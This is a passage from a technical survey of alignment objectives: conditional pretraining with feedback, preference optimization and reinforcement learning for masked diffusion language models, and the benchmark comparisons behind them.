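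Of the other objectives, reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-likelihood of each segment by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score. With β = 0.5, a sentence scoring −0.9 still has a weight of 0.17. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected score from R. Unlikelihood training adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each token of a bad segment, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This loss grows with p, from 0.1 at p = 0.1 to 1.6 at p = 0.8.

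Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each model with the same tools that had rated the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, almost 13 times lower. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more data might have reduced them further.

To estimate general ability, the team measured how far each model's distribution was from that of a much larger model, GPT-3 or its programming version. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between alignment and general ability on the toxicity task, and no other objective beat it on both in the remaining tasks. The distance measure favours models trained like GPT-3, so the team also used standard benchmarks. Conditional training slightly exceeded ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage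 and came close to it on GLUE after fine-tuning. It did less well on programming problems, where filtering was the only one of the five objectives to match ordinary pretraining when each model had 100 attempts.

In another test, InstructGPT wrote prompts designed to provoke unwanted output from the models, learning over ten rounds from the prompts that had worked best. After the last round, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times lower than ordinary models for toxicity and personal data, but their scores had kept rising without levelling off. Unlikelihood training gave the most robust model for toxicity but the least robust for personal data.

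These runs help test the mismatch argument because all five objectives used the same text collections and architecture. Conditional training and filtering both keep the next-token loss exactly, and they reduced unwanted output most reliably. That is consistent with the argument, but resemblance to the pretraining loss can't be the whole explanation. Reward-weighted regression is only a reweighted log-likelihood, yet it did little to reduce unwanted output and weakened the model's abilities more. Ordinary pretraining uses the same loss as conditional training on nearly the same text, and it produced the most unwanted output. The gain came from the labels, which marked the text to imitate.

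### Early feedback compared with alignment afterwards

Korbak and colleagues then compared using feedback throughout pretraining with the usual practice of adding it later. They took models trained normally on 50% or 90% of the training text and switched them to one of the five feedback objectives for the remaining 1.7 billion or 330 million tokens. These fine-tuned models saw the same text in the same order as the model trained with feedback from the start. The best results in the personal-data task were as follows.

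| Tokens trained with feedback | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| 3.3 billion (from the start) | 0.0013 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0018 |
| 330 million | 0.0023 |

The model trained with feedback throughout did best on all three tasks and was also harder to attack. In the personal-data task, the adversary needed ten rounds to push it to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

The total amount of text was equal, and conditional training uses the pretraining loss both early and late, so a change of loss can't explain the advantage of early feedback. The models that switched later had seen less labelled text, and they had also first learned behaviour that they then had to unlearn. The experiment can't separate these two effects, though a model with labels in only the first half of training would have helped. In practice the advantage of early feedback may be larger, since even 330 million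 tokens were 10% of the training tokens here, and developers usually use a far smaller share for fine-tuning.

The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the most common form of alignment. Korbak and colleagues tried it but excluded it because their results with it were worse than with supervised fine-tuning. Their finding therefore doesn't show that early feedback works better than a well-tuned reinforcement learning run, and results from models of this size are weak evidence of how the comparison would turn out on a large one.

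They do cite one application at larger scale, PaLM 2, in which Google added control markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data and obtained good results for toxicity. So it may be unnecessary to label every document, although labelling them all takes only modest compute because a small model can do the scoring.

The benefit is less certain to survive later training. In the main experiments, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GLUE to measure accuracy, but did not measure unwanted output afterwards. Conditional training ties good behaviour to a marker, and a chat model fine-tuned on unmarked conversations might stop responding to that marker. A direct test would apply the same instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to an ordinary model and a conditionally trained one, then measure their unwanted output again.

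## Language models trained by diffusion

Most language models generate text one token at a time from left to right, but some use diffusion. As with image diffusion models, developers cannot compute the likelihood of an output exactly, so alignment methods need a substitute. The likelihood bound used in pretraining works well for text too. However, the text is corrupted differently in pretraining than during generation, and several teams argue that alignment should use the kind of corrupted text that occurs during generation.

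### Masked diffusion and its bound

Masked diffusion, the most common kind, uses a mask symbol instead of Gaussian noise. Pretraining picks a masking level t between 0 and 1 at random and replaces each token with the mask symbol with probability t. The network reads the whole partly masked text and predicts a probability distribution over tokens at each masked position. The loss is the negative log-probability of the original tokens at those positions.

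To generate an answer, the sampler starts with every token of the answer masked. At each step, the network predicts all the masked tokens, and the sampler keeps some predictions, usually the most confident, and masks the rest again. Many models generate the answer in blocks from left to right and fill in several tokens of a block at once.

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, write the ELBO for an answer y to a prompt x as

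log π_θ(y | x) ≥ E[ (1/t) · Σ_masked log p_θ(y_i | y_t, x) ]

where y_t is the answer after masking at level t. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. An equivalent version draws the number of masked tokens l evenly between 1 and the answer's length L, and replaces 1/t with L/l.

Suppose the network is scoring the two-token answer "New York". When both words are masked, it gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and "York" 0.25. When only one is masked, it gives that word 0.8. Masking one word gives an estimate of 2 · log 0.8 = −0.45, and masking both gives log 0.5 + log 0.25 = −2.08. The ELBO is the average of the two, −1.26, which corresponds to a probability of 28%.

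The ELBO is also an average over the orders in which a sampler could fill in the words. The probability of writing "New York" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% if the sampler starts with "New" and 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% if it starts with "York". A sampler that chose the order at random would write "New York" 30% of the time, slightly above the bound. But if "York" is the network's best guess for the second position, a sampler that begins where the network is most confident always starts with the first position. It writes "New York" 40% of the time and never uses the other order, which affects only the bound.

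### Preference optimization with the pretraining bound

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put this bound into DPO. They started from LLaDA 8B Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion weights that had already gone through SFT. With B for the ELBO, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(s), with s = β·[B_θ(y_w) − B_ref(y_w)] − β·[B_θ(y_l) − B_ref(y_l)]

Developers can only estimate the four ELBOs, using a few random masks for each. In the "New York" example, a single estimate is either −0.45 or −2.08, never −1.26. Such errors make the gradient noisier, and because the logistic loss is curved, they also shift its average value. Zhu and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of the estimated s limits this shift, and that the added variance of the loss is at most four times the variance of s. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), therefore tries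 to estimate s more precisely.

The simplest remedy is to use more masks, eight per ELBO in the final model. Another is to draw a new masking level for every mask. With n levels and m masks at each, the variance of an ELBO estimate is

V_level/n + V_mask/(n·m)

For a fixed n·m, the second term stays the same and the first is smallest when m = 1. VRPO also uses the same masks for the model and its reference, so most of their errors cancel in the difference.

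The table compares these choices. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard tests chat quality. The two variance columns cover only the noise from estimating the ELBOs.

| Masks per ELBO | Variance of s | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
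| 4, all at one level | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4, each at its own level | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| As above, but separate masks for the reference | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |
| 8, each at its own level | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |

Using separate masks for the reference model raised the variance of s almost a thousandfold, yet three of the four scores changed by less than two points, and Arena-Hard improved. The variance of the gradient explains these results better than the variance of s does. The logistic function caps the weight of each pair, which limits the size of the update even when the error in s is huge.

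With eight masks, LLaDA 1.5 beat the SFT-only model on all nine benchmarks, although the gain on Math, a set of competition problems, was only 0.4 points. Training on 350,000 preference pairs took about eight times as much computation as it would have with one mask, but less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. The pretraining bound is evidently good enough for preference alignment. It is unclear whether another loss would have done better, since the main comparison was with a model that had no preference training.

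### Reinforcement learning on whole answers

GRPO computes a probability ratio for each token given the tokens before it, but a diffusion model doesn't generate tokens in a fixed order. One early adaptation, diffu-GRPO, predicted every token with the whole answer masked, which ignores how the answer's tokens depend on each other. Other adaptations used each token's contribution to the ELBO. Ou and colleagues object that only the sum of these contributions is a lower bound on a log-likelihood.

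Their method, ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimization (ESPO), treats the whole answer as one action and uses the ratio

ρ = exp( [B_θ(y) − B_old(y)] / L )

The division by length is essential. If an update raises the ELBO of a 256-token answer by 0.05 per token, the ratio is 1.05 with the division and about 360,000 without it.

Experiments on Sudoku compared two likelihood estimates, each used either token by token or for the whole answer. The estimate that masks the whole answer failed both ways. With the ELBO, the bound used in pretraining, token-by-token training worked at first and then collapsed. Training was stable only when the ELBO was used for the whole answer. Whether the pretraining bound works therefore depends on how the alignment loss uses it, and resemblance to pretraining alone is a poor predictor of the result.

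Averaged over three answer lengths, ESPO raised LLaDA's accuracy from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku and from 18.7% to 81.0% on the number puzzle Countdown. The gain on GSM8K was smaller, from 75.9% to 82.0%. Programs checked all these answers, so the results provide little evidence about human preferences. Extra mask samples slow training less than in VRPO because generating the answers takes most of the time. Using four mask samples instead of one lengthened training by 61%.

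*LLaDA2.1* (2026) applies the bound block by block. One pass through the network covers all the blocks at a given masking level, and the paper reports that this made the calculation faster by orders of magnitude.

### Training on the generation path

He, Renz and colleagues (2025) argue in *MDPO* that random masking prepares models poorly for generation. They examined the complete answer that LLaDA predicts at each step. On 500 competition problems, the final answer was correct for 18.2%, but for another 9.8% the model had reached a correct answer at an earlier step and then changed it. On Countdown, the figures were 38.7% and 6.2%.

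Masked diffusion policy optimization (MDPO) rewards these intermediate answers. The model generates with its usual sampler, and a program checks the prediction at every step. The score of a step is the change in reward it caused plus the average reward of all later predictions. A step that corrects a wrong answer scores 1 + 1 = 2 if the answer stays correct, while a step that permanently ruins a correct answer scores −1. The method compares scores across a group of eight runs, as GRPO does, and trains on the partly masked texts that the sampler produced.

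After 100 weight updates, with 256 denoising steps and blocks of 128 tokens, the results were as follows.

| Training | Competition mathematics (%) | Countdown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 20.7 |
| SFT with random masks | 41.8 | 28.6 |
| diffu-GRPO | 40.2 | 40.1 |
| MDPO | 42.8 | 70.7 |

MDPO's lead over SFT was large on Countdown but only one point on mathematics. Part of the problem can also be fixed without training. LLaDA's normal sampler never revises a token it has kept. He et al. let the sampler mask kept tokens again if the model had never been very confident about them. With only 64 steps, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 20.0% to 25.4%, close to the 26.2% that MDPO reached with the normal sampler.

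In *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of masks separately from reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, to predict masked tokens in the same 2,000 worked solutions and varied which tokens they masked.

| Masks used in fine-tuning | Tokens processed (millions) | Accuracy on competition mathematics (%) |
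|---|---|---|
| Random, one mask per solution | 1.1 | 39.6 |
| Random, 35 masks per solution | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| Random within blocks of 16, earlier blocks visible | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| The model's own order of unmasking | 39.2 | 54.4 |

With equal computation, training in the model's own order beat training with fully random masks by 9.3 points. Most of that gain came from working left to right, and following the model's exact order added only 1.8 points. The tests also generated text in blocks from left to right, which favours training that does the same.

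Their reinforcement learning method, TraceRL, records which tokens the sampler revealed at each step. It applies PPO's clipped ratio to each token, given only the text visible at that point. It merges neighbouring steps to save computation. If the sampler reveals one token per step, merging steps in groups of eight reduces the training passes for a 256-token answer from 256 to 32. TraceRL raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics benchmark from 70.2% to 75.6%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 74.3% to 78.5%.

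In direct comparisons, TraceRL also learned faster than two methods that use random masks. But both methods split the ELBO into per-token terms, an approach that collapsed in ESPO's Sudoku test, so the result doesn't show that TraceRL would beat a method that uses the ELBO without splitting it.

Following the path can also help a model adapt to larger blocks. The score of a model trained to fill blocks of four tokens dropped from 67.4% to 60.2% when it had to fill blocks of eight, and TraceRL brought it back to 67.7%. *T* (2026) builds on TraceRL to enlarge the blocks gradually.

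### Comparisons from 2026

*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute as a tradeoff. Methods based on the ELBO take little compute and match the pretraining objective, but they misestimate how likely the sampler was to produce an answer. Methods that follow the sampler's path are unbiased in principle, but they take a lot of compute and don't match the pretraining objective.

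The "New York" example shows how the misjudgement arises. Suppose an update raises the network's initial probability for "York" from 0.25 to 0.40 and changes nothing else. The confident sampler still begins with "New" and writes "New York" 40% of the time, so the correct ratio is 1, but the ratio of the bounds, before any division by length, is 1.26.

Guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD) keeps the random masks but drops the ratio. For a generated answer with advantage A, it minimises

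L = ( log[p_θ(y | y_t)/p_old(y | y_t)] − ψ·A )²

plus a similar term that holds the model near the reference. With ψ = 0.5 and A = 1, training raises the log-probability of the masked tokens by 0.5 and then stops, much as in one of the losses that Choi and colleagues tested on images. A second version first centres the log-probabilities at each position.

The table shows LLaDA's accuracy averaged over three answer lengths. The DMPO listed here, which is unrelated to the image method of that name, multiplies the pretraining loss on each answer by exp(ψ·A), so it stays closest to pretraining.

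| Method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 |
| DMPO | 25.6 | 77.0 | 80.8 |
| ESPO | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| GDSD | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| GDSD, centred | 91.0 | 80.4 | 84.0 |

The gap was wider on Dream-7B, where ESPO scored 71.8% on Sudoku and the centred version of GDSD scored 91.4%. If Tang and colleagues are right about the cause, random masks can give good results, and the harm comes from treating the bound as the sampler's likelihood. DMPO's low Sudoku score also suggests that staying closest to the pretraining loss is not the safest choice. A likely reason for the low score is that DMPO's weights are always positive, as in reward-weighted regression.

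Some of these scores come from other papers and may be unreliable. For wd1, another method for LLaDA, Tang and colleagues report an average of 53.9% on Sudoku, while Ou and colleagues report 23.1%. More importantly, the comparison omits TraceRL and MDPO, and the papers that introduced them did not test them against ESPO or GDSD. TraceRL's published scores are for other base models, and MDPO's Countdown scores come from a run of only 100 weight updates, so neither set of scores is enough to determine which approach is better.

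Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) also take the path-following approach in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*. They derive a policy gradient over denoising steps that doesn't require the likelihood of the whole answer. To limit computation, they train only on steps selected using the model's uncertainty, and estimate each step's advantage by having the model complete the answer in a single step.

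### Why text can differ from images

For image models, matching pretraining is nearly the same as matching generation. If the model is accurate, the partly denoised images in a sampling run have the same distribution at each noise level as training images with noise added, so the network has already been trained on the kind of input it receives during generation.

With masked text, the inputs used in pretraining no longer match those that arise during sampling. There are about 10²⁹ ways to mask half of a 100-token answer, and only one leaves exactly the first 50 tokens visible, as a strict left-to-right sampler would halfway through. Developers could restore the match by unmasking tokens in random order, but He and colleagues note that this works poorly in practice. Alignment then has to favour either the masks used in pretraining or those produced by the sampler.

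Training a model to suit one sampler can make it worse with others. When He and colleagues trained only on answers generated in blocks, the model improved most at generating in blocks and often got worse at generating the whole answer at once. Training only on whole-answer generation had the opposite effect, and a mixture gave more balanced results. Random masks don't depend on the sampler, which is an advantage if users will run the model in several ways.

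The case against step likelihoods is also weaker for text. In image models, the target for one denoising step still contains noise, which slows learning. In TraceRL, a token the sampler reveals is already part of the finished answer, so the target is clean. Step likelihoods and the ELBO then differ only in which partly masked texts the model trains on. Choi and colleagues' finding that the ELBO speeds up alignment for images is therefore compatible with TraceRL's gains from following the sampler's path.

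### Reward and diversity

*Target Concrete Score Matching*, by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), takes the idea of a shared objective further than the other work on text, with a framework that covers both pretraining and alignment. The model learns concrete scores, which are ratios between the probabilities of a text and of similar texts, such as those that differ by one token. In pretraining, the ratios come from the data. To add a reward, the method multiplies the ratio for replacing text y with y′ by exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β), and the intractable constant Z cancels. If changing "dull" to "brilliant" raises the reward by 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio grows by a factor of 7.4.

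For preference pairs, the framework leads to a loss that separates winners from losers:

L = −log[ρ_w/(1 + ρ_w)] − log[1/(1 + ρ_l)], with ρ = p_θ/(β·p_pre)

Here p_pre is the pretrained model. Although the two losses share a derivation, this logistic loss looks quite different from the cross-entropy used in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tried the logistic loss on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and four values of β between 0.1 and 5. Higher values of β gave higher rewards but lower entropy, meaning less varied samples.

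β has an unusual role in this formula. At the start of training ρ equals 1/β, so with β = 5 the winner's gradient has a weight of 0.83 and the loser's 0.17. With β = 0.1 the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. The setting that began closest to plain imitation of the preferred reviews was therefore the one that ended with the least variety. Some narrowing is to be expected, because favourable film reviews are a narrower kind of text than the web pages used in pretraining. The experiment covered one task and no competing loss, so it can't show whether another loss would have kept more variety at the same reward.

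In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) found a similar narrowing when they applied reinforcement learning to diffusion language models. Reward-driven updates concentrated probability on a few denoising paths, so repeated sampling found fewer of the other correct solutions. They instead trained the model to match the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward, rather than only to maximise reward. In their tests on mathematics and programming, this was the only alignment method that beat the base model on every benchmark at every answer length, and the gains persisted as they drew more samples per problem.
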